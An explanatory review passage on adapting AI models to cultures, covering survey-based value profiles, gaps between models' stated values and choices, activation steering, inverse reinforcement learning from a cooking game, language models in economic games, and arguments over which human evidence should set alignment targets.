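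Before participants saw the questions, the researchers used AI models to remove those on which everyone would be likely to apply the same priorities, which made prediction harder still. They also took the lists of values from answers that AI models had given while playing members of different cultures. Participants could add their own values, but the models' portrayals of each culture still influenced what they saw.

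Finally, the result concerns individuals, and a 21-item questionnaire has only about two items for each of the ten values. National averages might predict national tendencies better, as they did to some extent in the research on trust. The result is good evidence against using a general profile of a person's values to infer what they would put first in a dilemma, but a survey question about a particular subject might still predict choices on that subject.

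Yao and colleagues recommend asking people for their priorities in concrete cases. They doubt that engineers can infer these priorities from which of two AI responses a person prefers. In PRISM, an existing collection of such preferences, they examined conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4 per cent of the users' explanations mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7 per cent mentioned helpfulness. People can also give the same answer for different reasons. One participant in Singapore and one in China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation, the first to promote accuracy and the second mainly to protect social order.

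### Survey questions turned into dilemmas

Dang and colleagues obtained a more favourable result using cases that matched the survey questions more closely. They had an AI model write dilemmas on the subjects of ten WVS questions, each with two opposing options. In place of a question about the importance of religion, for example, the respondent has to support or oppose a company's proposal to exchange religious holidays for elective ones.

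To check the dilemmas, the researchers gave 65 people in Vietnam the ten original questions and three dilemmas on each subject. They report that people's direct answers significantly predicted their choices in the dilemmas for six of the ten subjects on at least one of two statistical tests. The correlations were 0.65 for the importance of God, 0.58 for respect for authority, 0.57 for homosexuality and 0.41 for children's autonomy. For abortion, only the other test was significant.

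The sixth subject was trust, where the correlation was significant but negative (−0.30). People who gave the more trusting answer tended to make the less trusting choices, which counts against the method. Direct answers therefore worked for about half of the subjects. They failed for happiness, national pride, signing petitions and the country's priorities. In several of these cases, the dilemmas tested something different from the question. The happiness dilemmas, for instance, made people choose between happiness and duty, while the question asked how happy they were.

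A correlation of 0.65 means that, if two people differ in how important God is to them, the more religious one will also make the more religious choices roughly seven times out of ten. This result differs from Re³Culture's mostly because the question and the dilemma concern the same subject, and the options leave little room for anything else. In Re³Culture, a score for a broad value such as security had to predict that value's rank in questions about anything from marriage to politics. In trust research, too, correlations were much stronger when the survey question named the people participants then played with.

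The Vietnamese study was small and covered one country, and participants who had just said that religion was important to them may have wanted to appear consistent. Neither study required participants to act on their answers, so the evidence is about judgements rather than behaviour.

Dang and colleagues then used the dilemmas to measure and change models. Instead of reading a model's written reply, they looked at the scores it computes for the answers "A" and "B" before producing any text. If the score is *z*₁ for the secular option and *z*₂ for the traditional one, the model's secular preference is

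*P* = exp(*z*₁) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂))

For scores of 2 and 1, *P* is about 0.73. This avoids refusals and shows how strongly a model leans towards one option.

They changed the model using *activation steering*. They recorded the numbers the model computes internally when it reads a dilemma with one option, and again with the opposite option. The average difference between the two sets of numbers is a direction, *v*. While the model ran, they added a multiple of *v* to its internal state *h*, giving *h* + *αv*.

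Combining a detailed profile with steering worked much better than naming the country. On the cultural map, Qwen started 3.59 units from India. The prompt "You are a person born in India" reduced the distance to 3.48, a detailed profile reduced it to 2.40, and the profile combined with steering reduced it to 0.63. The distance fell so far partly because the researchers had chosen *α* to minimise it for each country, although they did this on separate dilemmas. Steering was also imprecise, because moving a model along one of the map's two dimensions also moved it along the other. An engineer who adjusted its answers about tolerance might therefore change its answers about religion too.

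Another difficulty with these distances is that the models' positions come from their choices in dilemmas, while the countries' positions come from people's survey answers. The comparison is fair only if people's answers agree with their choices. The researchers checked this with 65 Vietnamese people and confirmed it for half of the subjects.

### What models state and what they choose

Survey-based adaptation also assumes that a model which states a country's values will apply them. Researchers test this by comparing a model's stated values with the options it selects in concrete cases. A language model gives up nothing when it picks an option, so its choices do not reveal norms in the way that choices in a paid game might.

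In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested seven models in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria or work in India. In each setting, they asked whether the model agreed with each of 56 values, then had it choose between an action that expresses the value and one that opposes it. The model's answer and its choice conflicted in 14 to 19 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

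The researchers emphasise a different measure, the F1 score, which makes the gap look larger. F1 here concerns only the values that a model rejects in word or deed. Suppose that a model rejects 20 of 100 values when asked and chooses the opposing action for 20, but only 12 values are on both lists. Statement and choice then conflict in 16 cases out of 100, while F1 is

2 × 12 / (20 + 20) = 0.60

The models' actual scores ranged from about 0.15 to 0.67. Several models scored lower for African and Asian countries than for Western ones. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines. If newer models show the same pattern, their stated values would be a worse guide to their choices where adaptation is most needed.

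However, some of the conflicts may come from the actions rather than the models. An AI model wrote the actions, and human annotators judged 88 per cent of a sample to be correct. Errors like those in the other 12 per cent could account for much of the conflict rate of 14 to 19 per cent. Other actions make sense for reasons unrelated to the value. In one conflict, a model rejected "social power" at work in India but chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines, which most managers do without any desire for power.

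To compare models with people, Huang and colleagues took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two AI models write responses that each expressed one of Schwartz's ten values. Ten models from American and Chinese companies and 47 people born in the United States chose among four responses at a time and completed a values questionnaire. The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.41 for the people and 0.32 for the models. With ten values to compare, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so neither figure is precise.

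The ten models made almost identical choices, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair. Individual people differed widely, with correlations from −0.79 to 0.98, but their average choices correlated with the models' at 0.99. A likely reason is that some responses were better advice. If the response that expresses benevolence is usually the most sensible one, most respondents will choose it even if benevolence is not their highest value. The gap between stated values and choices may then be due more to the options than to incoherence in people or models.

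The researchers also gave four of the models a value to follow. The models were better at selecting the response that best reflected the value (88.7 per cent correct on average) than at choosing a response while playing a person who holds it. Accuracy fell most for Gemini, by up to 6.6 percentage points. Similarly, in the WVS results, predicting a person's answer worked better than playing the person.

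Mahajan and colleagues showed how much the permitted answers affect the measured gap between a model's stated values and its choices in dilemmas. They asked 24 models to choose between two values at a time from a set of 16, such as truthfulness and privacy, and ranked the values by how often each model chose them. They made a second ranking from each model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side every time, the correlation between the two rankings varied greatly from model to model.

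When the team also allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers in the comparisons of values, the correlation rose markedly. For Llama-3.1-405B, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Models gave one of these neutral answers in at least 48 per cent of the comparisons. Without neutral answers, a model with no preference between privacy and creativity still has to name one, and if it later favours the other in a dilemma, the researchers record a gap that doesn't reflect any initial preference.

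When the team allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below. Many models then stayed neutral so often that they made too few choices for a reliable ranking. The dilemmas were about risks from AI, not cultural differences, but Huang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues also made models choose, so their results could contain the same kind of noise.

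Finally, Mahajan and colleagues tried to close the gap between models' value rankings and their choices by writing each model's own ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. This brought rankings and choices closer together in a few small models but moved them further apart in many others, including all the Claude models. In earlier work that they cite, a similar method improved agreement by about 23 per cent with three values and by about 4 per cent with six. A prompt with a long profile of a country's values may therefore influence a model's choices less than one that names two or three.

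## Fitting AI models to observed behaviour

Children learn much of what their community values by watching what people do. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, propose that an AI system could adapt to a culture in the same way, by learning from people's actions instead of their survey answers. They tested the idea on a small agent that learned from people's moves in a computer game. Other researchers have language models play economic games, sometimes in the role of members of a particular society, and compare the results with human play.

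### Sharing onions in an unfair kitchen

Oliveira and colleagues recruited 300 adults in the United States through online platforms, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. The team expected the Latino participants to help others more, because earlier research had described Latinos in the United States as more collectivistic.

Each participant controlled a cook in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. To make a soup, the cook carried onions to a pot until it held three, filled a bowl and delivered it for 10 points. A round lasted 60 seconds. Another cook worked in the other half of the kitchen. The onions were close to the stove on the left and far from it on the right. The cook on the left could leave an onion on a shared counter for the other cook, but this took time away from making soup. The researchers did not tell participants that the other cook was a computer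 program. When the program played on the right, it called for help each time it passed the counter empty-handed.

In the first round, when the participants were on the left, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants gave away 0.14. The difference was statistically significant but much smaller than the variation within each group (standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21).

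In the second round the participants played on the right, and the program helped a randomly chosen half of them. Back on the left in the third round, those it had helped shared about twice as much as before, while the others hardly changed. The effect of one minute of help was therefore about as large as the difference between the study's two groups, which was statistically significant only in the first round. The researchers trained their agents on first-round data, and the agents might have learned something else from third-round data.

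The game was not incentivised. Helping reduced participants' points but not their pay, since everyone received a fixed fee. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that paying people for each soup could change the difference between the groups. The groups also differed in gender, with women making up 78 per cent of the White participants and 52 per cent of the Latino participants. The researchers note that gender and political leaning also influenced behaviour, so part of the apparent cultural difference could be a difference between women and men.

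### From actions to a reward function

Oliveira and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the goals that would explain people's actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and the agent learns which actions bring the most reward. IRL works back from people's actions to the reward function. The researchers chose it because an agent built only to give away onions as often as the group did would have no basis for choosing actions in a different kitchen.

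The researchers extracted 2,958 trips from the first round. Each trip began when a participant picked up an onion and ended when she put it in her own pot or, in 476 cases, on the shared counter. They described every moment of a trip with 18 numerical features, including the cook's position and whether there was an onion on the counter, in the cook's pot or in the other cook's hands. A small neural network turned these features into a reward.

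At first the network's rewards were arbitrary. An agent learned by trial and error to collect as much of this reward as it could, and the training program compared how often the agent and the people reached each situation. It then changed the reward for a situation *s* in proportion to

*μ*(people, *s*) − *μ*(agent, *s*)

where each *μ* is how often the people or the agent reached *s*. Suppose that people end 20 trips in 100 with an onion on the counter, while the agent ends only 5 that way. The difference is positive, so the reward for an onion on the counter rises, and after retraining the agent shares more. The program repeats these steps to bring the agent's behaviour closer to people's.

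The researchers trained a separate reward function on each group. The reward for the other cook having an onion comes close to an altruism term, although the researchers didn't build altruism into either function. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, this reward was 0.08 in the function learned from White participants and 0.27 in the one learned from Latino participants.

The team then rearranged the kitchen in six ways without retraining the agents. For each layout, they compared the average reward along a path ending in sharing with that along a path ending in cooking. The function learned from Latino participants favoured sharing more in all six layouts. Both functions favoured sharing more where it took fewer steps than cooking.

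### Why many reward functions fit the same actions

The weights 0.08 and 0.27 look like measurements of how much each group cares about another person. However, very different reward functions can predict the same behaviour, and the type of IRL that Oliveira and colleagues used does not remove this ambiguity. It assumes that people usually, but not always, take the more rewarding path. If a cook can only share an onion or cook it, and the total rewards are *R*(share) and *R*(cook), she shares with probability

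*P* = exp(*R*(share)) / (exp(*R*(share)) + exp(*R*(cook)))

If people share on 12 trips in 100, the equation implies that cooking is worth about 2 more than sharing. Only the difference affects the probability, so rewards of 3 for cooking and 1 for sharing fit as well as rewards of 10 and 8.

The ambiguity is more serious when several features contribute to a reward. Suppose cooking is worth 3, so sharing must be worth 1. Sharing puts an onion first on the counter and then in the other cook's hands, and the reward of 1 could come from either step. The table shows three invented cooks who would all share on 12 trips in 100.

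| What the cook cares about | Reward for onion on counter | Reward for other cook having an onion | Total for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the call for help | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The other cook's supplies | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The other cook's supplies, though she dislikes using the counter | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the cook could open a door that lets the other cook reach the onions directly. The cook who only wants to answer the call would gain nothing by opening it, but the other two would. Researchers could not detect this difference by watching more trips in the original kitchen, just as they could not separate a strict norm from a strong wish to follow a mild one by running more dictator games. They would have to watch people in situations where the possible motives lead to different actions.

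The data from the cooking game come from a single kitchen layout. The recorded trips also ended when the participant put the onion down, before the other cook could pick it up, so they contain little direct evidence of how much she valued the other cook having an onion. Participants may also have helped out of fairness, since the kitchen put the other cook at a disadvantage. Someone who wants equal scores would help in this game but might not help a cook who was already ahead. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that their reward functions may have captured fairness as well as altruism.

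### From onions to money

The researchers tested whether the learned rewards could guide decisions in an unfamiliar setting by giving them to an agent that could donate money to another agent. The first agent starts with 5 units and the second with 2. At each of 100 steps, the first agent either keeps its money or donates 1 unit. Each agent also loses 1 unit per step or, with a probability of 20 per cent, 2 units. Every 6 to 10 steps, the first agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units and the second receives 2.

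The researchers translated the features by hand. "Onions in pot" became "I have the resource", and "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource". At each step, the reward was

(1 if the agent has money) + (*w* if the other has money) − (1 if the agent runs out)

with *w* set to 0.08 or 0.27. The agent with the weight learned from Latino participants donated more often.

This result follows almost directly from the weights. Each step without money lowers the agent's total reward by about 2, because it loses a reward of 1 and receives a penalty of 1. A donation that spares the other agent one step without money adds *w*. Donating is therefore worthwhile if, on average, it adds less than *w*/2 of a step to the agent's own time without money. This limit is 0.04 for the weight learned from White participants and 0.135 for the one learned from Latino participants, so an agent with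 the second weight will take more than three times the risk.

No people played the donation game, so the test shows that a learned reward can carry over to a new task, but not that the two groups would play the game differently. Oliveira and colleagues say that if people played differently from the agents, the agents would be culturally misaligned. As a reason to expect such differences, they cite Maasai men, who played the trust game differently when the experimenter, Lee Cronk, described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. The Orma similarly treated the public goods game as a harambee.

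The samples are also a narrow basis for conclusions about culture. Both groups lived in the same country, and the researchers counted as Latino anyone who was born in Latin America or had ancestors from there, which combines people with roots in some twenty countries. The researchers studied only one kind of help and call their work a proof of concept. They also warn that an agent that learns by observation can pick up a community's prejudices along with its generosity, and they suggest filtering what it learns and does.

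### Language models as members of small societies

Inverse reinforcement learning requires thousands of recorded actions, which nobody has for most communities. Language models are trained on much text about different societies, so a researcher can try describing a society to a model and telling the model to play as a member. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025) did this for the Aché, Hadza, Machiguenga, Orma, Tsimane and Yanomami. All but the Yanomami had played the ultimatum game in Henrich and colleagues' fieldwork.

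González Bonorino and colleagues built what they call a synthetic cultural agent for each society. A program searched Google for what characterises the society and downloaded the top results. For the Hadza, these included Wikipedia, National Geographic, a radio story about gut bacteria and a blog post that called their lifestyle "depression-proof". The program split the text into chunks and selected the most relevant ones, and GPT-4 used them to write a short profile covering subjects such as kinship, values and the economy. GPT-3.5, an early model that OpenAI has since replaced, then received the profile and an instruction to answer as a representative member of the tribe.

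The agents played for a hypothetical $10, described as a day's earnings. They answered yes or no to each possible offer from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of 10, rather than naming an offer, and they answered each one 100 times. The table compares them with the people Henrich and colleagues studied. A low offer is 20 per cent or less for the people and 10 to 30 per cent for the agents.

| Society | People's average offer (%) | Offer the agents most often agreed to make (%) | Low offers people refused | Low offers agents refused (%) |
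|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aché | 48 | 60 | 0 of 2 | 73 |
| Orma | 44 | 60 | none made | 72 |
| Tsimane | 37 | 60, 70 | 0 of 5 | 68 |
| Hadza | 33 | 60 | 9 of 21 | 77 |
| Machiguenga | 26 | 60 | 1 of 10 | 54 |

González Bonorino and colleagues describe the agents' behaviour as qualitatively similar to people's. The best support for this is that the agents' answers differed between societies and that the Hadza agent refused low offers more often than the Machiguenga agent, as the real Hadza did. It also refused them more often than the Tsimane agent, but that difference was not statistically significant.

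The agents' offers and refusal rates are far from those of the real groups. Real Machiguenga most often offered 15 per cent, but the Machiguenga agent agreed to offer 60 per cent in 75 out of 100 attempts, more often than any other agent. The real Tsimane accepted every offer, but the Tsimane agent refused even an equal split about four times in ten.

The researchers suggest that the profiles may reflect how these societies have changed since the fieldwork, as markets and larger communities tend to make people's behaviour more like that of Western students. However, the same model refused nearly every offer of half or less even without a profile, so the agents probably refused so often because of the model's own tendencies.

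The dictator results are even harder to interpret. Each agent considered 1,100 proposed gifts and agreed to between 4 and 46 of them. In a real dictator game, the dictator must choose a division, but an agent that rejects every gift from nothing to half has not chosen one. The wording of the question may have caused some of these refusals, since it asked whether the agent would give "at most" a certain amount.

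Prompt details can affect newer models too. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on games including the dictator, ultimatum and public goods games. When the models had to choose from a list of options instead of answering freely, their choices changed significantly in about half of the games. Giving a model a persona, such as an occupation, also changed its preferences.

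Where a synthetic agent does match people, it may be repeating published results. Henrich's article on the Machiguenga appeared in 2000 and the first report on the fifteen societies in 2001, so the findings had circulated online for two decades before GPT-3.5. The web pages used for the profiles could also have mentioned them. González Bonorino and colleagues did not test for this. The agents clearly did not reproduce the published averages, but the model could still have learned that the Hadza refuse low offers and the Machiguenga do not, and the agents match people best on this comparison.

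In a fair test, researchers would profile a society before anyone had run the games there, record the agents' answers and then do the fieldwork. González Bonorino and colleagues recommend such a test. Their Yanomami agent refused 91 per cent of low offers, a prediction that the fieldwork could check.

### When models can punish one another

Researchers also have models play without assigning them a culture, which shows the tendencies an engineer would have to overcome. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses the public goods game from Herrmann and colleagues' study of 16 cities, in which each player receives 20 tokens per round. The players were copies of Qwen 2.5, a family of openly available models, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The round-by-round human data came from St. Gallen.

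When nobody could punish, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size. With punishment, people gave about 15 tokens in the final round instead of 3, but the models gave between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less than without it.

The largest model seems to have learned that people cooperate conditionally. When Teo told it what the others would contribute on average, it raised its own contribution by about half a token or more for each additional token from them, much as people do. But its contributions over successive rounds did not reproduce the human decline. It also mostly kept contributing when told in the instructions that the round was the last, although people tend to give less at the end.

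The comparison used data from St. Gallen and would have looked different with data from some of the other 15 cities. In Athens and Riyadh, the option to punish slightly lowered contributions. Models of three sizes punished high contributors more than low ones, which resembles the antisocial punishment in those cities. The resemblance is superficial, because people there may have been retaliating, whereas the models' punishments were almost unrelated to those they had just received. The pattern also reversed in the largest model, which punished low contributors more. An engineer who compared only total contributions could wrongly conclude that a model had adapted to Athens.

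A group made up of copies of one model is also too uniform. In Teo's data, making the answers more random spread the choices around a single typical value, whereas human groups contain different types of players. Combining models with different settings reproduced more of the variation seen in human groups.

### Reasoning models that free-ride

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), several reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, cooperated less than other models. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In every round, each copy received 20 tokens and joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group where they could not. The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment of the same kind. A free rider is a player who contributes 5 tokens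 or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Free riders (%) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | not reported | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 | 0.60 |

The last three are reasoning models. o1-mini's explanations included the correct point that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff where nobody could punish it. But with medium reasoning, o3-mini contributed around half its tokens whatever the others did, so not every reasoning model was a free rider. The result for o1-preview comes from a single run, and all of these models date from early 2025 or before. Teo cites a larger 2026 benchmark, in which Affonso ran 25 models through 38 games and found that the most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as often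 as the least cooperative.

These models differ from one another about as much as societies do. In the experiment by Herrmann and colleagues, average contributions with punishment ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18.0 in Boston, about the same range as in the table. The rules were not the same, but replacing one model with another could easily change an agent's cooperation more than any cultural instruction does.

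Llama contributed almost exactly as much as people did, but it hardly ever punished. People punished more often than they rewarded, while all the models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested preferred rewards. If an engineer chose average contributions as the target, Llama would look perfectly adapted, even though it would treat someone who broke the rules quite differently from how a person would.

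### The language and the currency of the prompt

A designer might try to get Vietnamese behaviour by writing the prompt in Vietnamese, hoping that the model has learned how people cooperate from text in their own languages. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a model play a public goods game in English or Vietnamese. Cooperation tended to start higher in English and fall faster in Vietnamese. Among models instructed to be cooperative, GPT-4o cooperated much more in English than in Vietnamese, Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a moderate gap and Mistral Large showed almost none.

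Huynh and colleagues attribute such differences to "Linguistic-Cultural Priming", but a Vietnamese tendency in the training text should appear in every model trained on a great deal of Vietnamese, not just one of them. A later experiment by some of the same researchers casts more doubt on this explanation. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five newer commercial models play 10,000 prisoner's dilemmas in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets a penalty of 10 and the other gets none.

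Language made a considerable difference, but the most cooperative language varied by model. Some of the differences may come from the translations. The Chinese and Arabic prompts described the outcomes as penalties but told the players to maximise their reward, so a model that followed the instruction literally might have aimed for the wrong outcome. This could also explain why Huynh and colleagues, who used the same software, reported the most unconditional defection in Arabic. Han and colleagues conclude that their results do not identify a cultural mechanism.

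The main experiment multiplied all the penalties by the same factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. In theory, this leaves the game unchanged, because the penalties stay in the same proportion to one another. Yet cooperation ranged from 27 to 91 per cent for Grok 4.20 and from 37 to 45 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, depending on the factor.

Currency conversion complicates comparisons between countries. Experimenters pay people in local money, and $10 is more than 200,000 Vietnamese dong. A designer who translates a game and converts the currency changes the numbers as well as the language, so the model may respond to the larger numbers and appear to have adapted to Vietnam.

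Describing the player's character is not a reliable alternative. At every scale, Grok and Qwen3 cooperated more when the prompt said "You are selfish" than when it said "You are cooperative". The researchers do not know why. A designer who adds "You come from a cooperative culture" should therefore check how it affects the model's behaviour.

Han and colleagues compared the models with a mathematical theory of evolving strategies rather than with human players, so their results don't show whether prompts in the local language bring models closer to local people. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) did compare models with people in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, but on gambling rather than cooperation. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, sex, education, income and city of 1,307 people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, and had the models predict each person's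 choices between lotteries. In one question from Sydney, the person could choose 8 for certain or an equal chance of 0.5 and 20.

To measure attitudes to risk, Song and colleagues assumed that people value a sum *x* at

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

where a higher *r* means a stronger dislike of risk. Somebody with an *r* of 0 cares only about the average and takes the gamble, which is worth 10.25 on average. With an *r* of 0.5, the value of a sum is proportional to its square root. The certain 8 then scores 2.83 and the gamble averages 2.59, so that person takes the 8.

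Both models predicted more caution than people showed. In Hong Kong and Nanjing, prompts in Chinese, the everyday language of most respondents, produced less accurate predictions than prompts in English. The human answers came from transport surveys, and the Dhaka sample consisted mainly of taxi drivers, so the data are not a good measure of national attitudes to risk. They still allow a direct test of whether prompting in the local language improves a model's predictions.

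## Which evidence should set the target

An AI system can closely match survey answers or observed behaviour and still act in ways that the people it serves would reject. Better measurement cannot rule this out, because deciding what to match is partly a moral decision. An engineer could match what people endorse, what they do when it means giving something up, or what they consider appropriate in concrete cases. She could also hold that no description of people should set the target alone, since a common practice may be wrong.

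Two invented cases, modelled on findings from earlier sections, show where these positions differ. In the first, residents of a city often pay to punish neighbours who contribute to a shared fund, as students in Athens and Muscat did. One resident has an AI agent that pays into the fund for him and can spend his money on fining other members. In the second, nearly everyone in a country says cheating is never justified, but many employees claim for taxi rides they never took. An AI agent fills in one employee's expense claims.

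### Match what people endorse

An employee who claims expenses for taxi rides he never took can sincerely believe that doing so is wrong. His behaviour reflects temptation and habit as well as his values, whereas his answer to a survey question is at least about what people ought to do. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) adds a practical reason to start from a community's moral beliefs. Shared ideals help people solve collective problems and live together, so it may be prudent for AI to follow them even if there are no moral facts behind them. Doing so would also keep AI from serving many malicious goals.

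Social media companies already have to choose between stated wishes and behaviour. Most rank posts by predicted engagement, such as replies, shares and time spent watching, assuming that users engage with what they want to see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten posts that the company's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then went through all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

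The posts the algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). Users very slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall (0.06) but liked its political posts less than the recent ones (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. For political posts, an engineer who relied on users' behaviour would therefore have built a different feed from an engineer who asked users what they liked.

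Milli and colleagues also constructed a hypothetical feed for each user from the ten posts, out of about twenty, that the user said they most wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan, which supports matching endorsements. But the drop in partisanship and hostility came almost entirely from removing posts by the user's political opponents and posts hostile to the user's own side. Posts hostile to opponents remained about as common. Endorsements can be one-sided, so a feed that follows them may leave people hearing mostly from those who agree with them. A larger pool of posts might give a different result, because the algorithm had picked half of these for engagement and polite posts from opponents may have been scarce.

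Defenders of endorsement can reply that the researchers asked about one post at a time. Someone who dislikes nearly every post from the other side might still endorse the principle that a feed should include both sides. But if the engineer accepts this reply, they have to decide which endorsement counts when a person's endorsements conflict.

In the expenses case, the endorsed rule is clear, and the agent claims only for real rides. This may leave the employee worse off if his employer keeps wages low on the assumption that everybody pads their claims. In the neighbourhood fund case, people condemn free riding, so the agent should contribute, but the survey questions about taxes, benefits and fares do not cover fining a neighbour who has paid in more than oneself.

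### Match what people do at a cost

The best argument for taking the target from costly behaviour is that it shows how much a value weighs against other things people want, such as the money an employee gives up by filing an honest claim. Gabriel adds the practical points that an AI system can observe behaviour as it happens, and that a system sensitive to people's preferences is less likely to do things nobody wants.

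Gabriel nevertheless rejects behaviour as the sole target. People make choices that harm them, for example because of addiction or ignorance. They also have preferences about other people's lives, and some of these preferences are malicious. Finally, people adapt to their circumstances. A cleaner, for example, might have accepted every wage she was offered because she thought she had no alternative. An agent that negotiated for her on this evidence would accept a low wage too. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that preferences inferred from choices are not enough for robust alignment.

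Inferring preferences from choices is itself uncertain, as the cooking game showed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann on this problem. Unless an engineer assumes something about how rational people are, people's choices cannot even rule out that they systematically act against their own preferences.

Supporters of using behaviour as evidence can answer that clicks and desperate bargains are poor examples, and that engineers should learn from more deliberate choices. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They compared the personal values of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values expressed in posts. The accounts that users had chosen to follow mostly posted content in line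 with the users' values (average rank correlation 0.30), but the algorithm tended to promote posts that were out of line with them (−0.15).

Likes and reposts also fitted users' values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), probably because people often reply to argue. According to documentation the company released in 2023, the algorithm could weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The results for replies are rough, since the researchers recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies are a small part of engagement. Still, engineers who say they are learning from behaviour need to specify which kind, since some kinds may fit users' values better than others.

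A deliberate choice is also different from a costly one, and cost is a poor test of value. In the neighbourhood fund, a resident who fines a contributor spends money and gets none back. If sacrifice showed what people value most, fining contributors would count among the city's deepest values, and the agent should do it too. Someone defending the cost test could say that the fines are only retaliation and express no norm, but he would need evidence other than the fines to know this.

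A rate measured across many people is a strange rule for an agent that serves one of them. In the expenses case, suppose that 30 claims in 100 contain an invented ride. An agent that matched this rate would falsify 30 of every 100 claims it filed, including some claims for employees who had never cheated.

### Match judgements of concrete cases

People often work out what they prefer only when they face a decision. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that the result depends on the context. In a narrow context such as shopping or planning a trip, people can usually say how they would trade quality against cost or time against comfort, and an AI system can learn that trade-off. An engineer who accepts this would ask people about the kind of decision the system will face. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024)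 goes further and proposes finding out which criteria people used in a choice. It counts a criterion as a value if the criterion is more than a means to something else.

Nobody can describe every case in advance, however, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves warn that a model of preferences in one context is unlikely to carry over to others. But the priorities behind a judgement may carry over better than the judgement itself. Yao and colleagues found that people's ranked priorities were more alike across situations when the community and the topic were the same. An engineer might therefore take the priorities people in Seoul ranked highest for one question about ageing parents and reuse them for a similar question, but not for one about taxes. Yao and colleagues present such reuse as a possibility and have not shown that it works.

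People judging a described case can also flatter themselves as easily as people answering a survey. Krupka and Weber's paid ratings reduce this problem, but they record what people believe their community approves of, and in Riyadh such beliefs were badly wrong.

Residents of the city with the fund could rate how appropriate it is to fine a neighbour who gave more than they did, one who gave less, and one who had imposed a fine the month before. The ratings would show whether people disapprove of the fines on contributors, excuse them as revenge, or think they are right. The agent should act differently in each case.

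Employees could likewise rate how bad it is to round up a fare, claim for a private ride or invent a ride. If they rate some of these as worse than others, the agent learns which claims to refuse and which to query. In the die-rolling experiments, however, many students rated every lie as equally bad. When people judge this way, asking about concrete cases adds little to the survey answer that cheating is never justified.

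### Let no description decide alone

If most residents thought it right to fine generous neighbours, an agent that followed their judgements would impose the fines. Gabriel argues that we cannot work out what we ought to do from what people do or believe alone, because they could be mistaken. Human data can help an AI system understand values, but somebody must still decide which people it should learn from and whether to exclude some of their behaviour. Gabriel also thinks that developers may need to build in constraints against oppressive or harmful practices, even widely supported ones.

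Somebody also has to choose the constraints. If engineers in one country decide that the customs of a city elsewhere are wrong, they impose their values on people who never agreed to them. Gabriel warns that encoding a single moral doctrine in powerful technology could lead to domination, so he looks for fair ways to choose principles. People with different moral outlooks might all accept certain principles, such as basic human rights, each for their own reasons. Designers could also follow the philosopher John Rawls and ask what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or their place in society. Or people could choose the principles by discussion and voting.

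Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise object to adding up everyone's preferences. They want the people affected to negotiate a separate standard for each role an AI system fills, much as accountants and doctors work under different rules.

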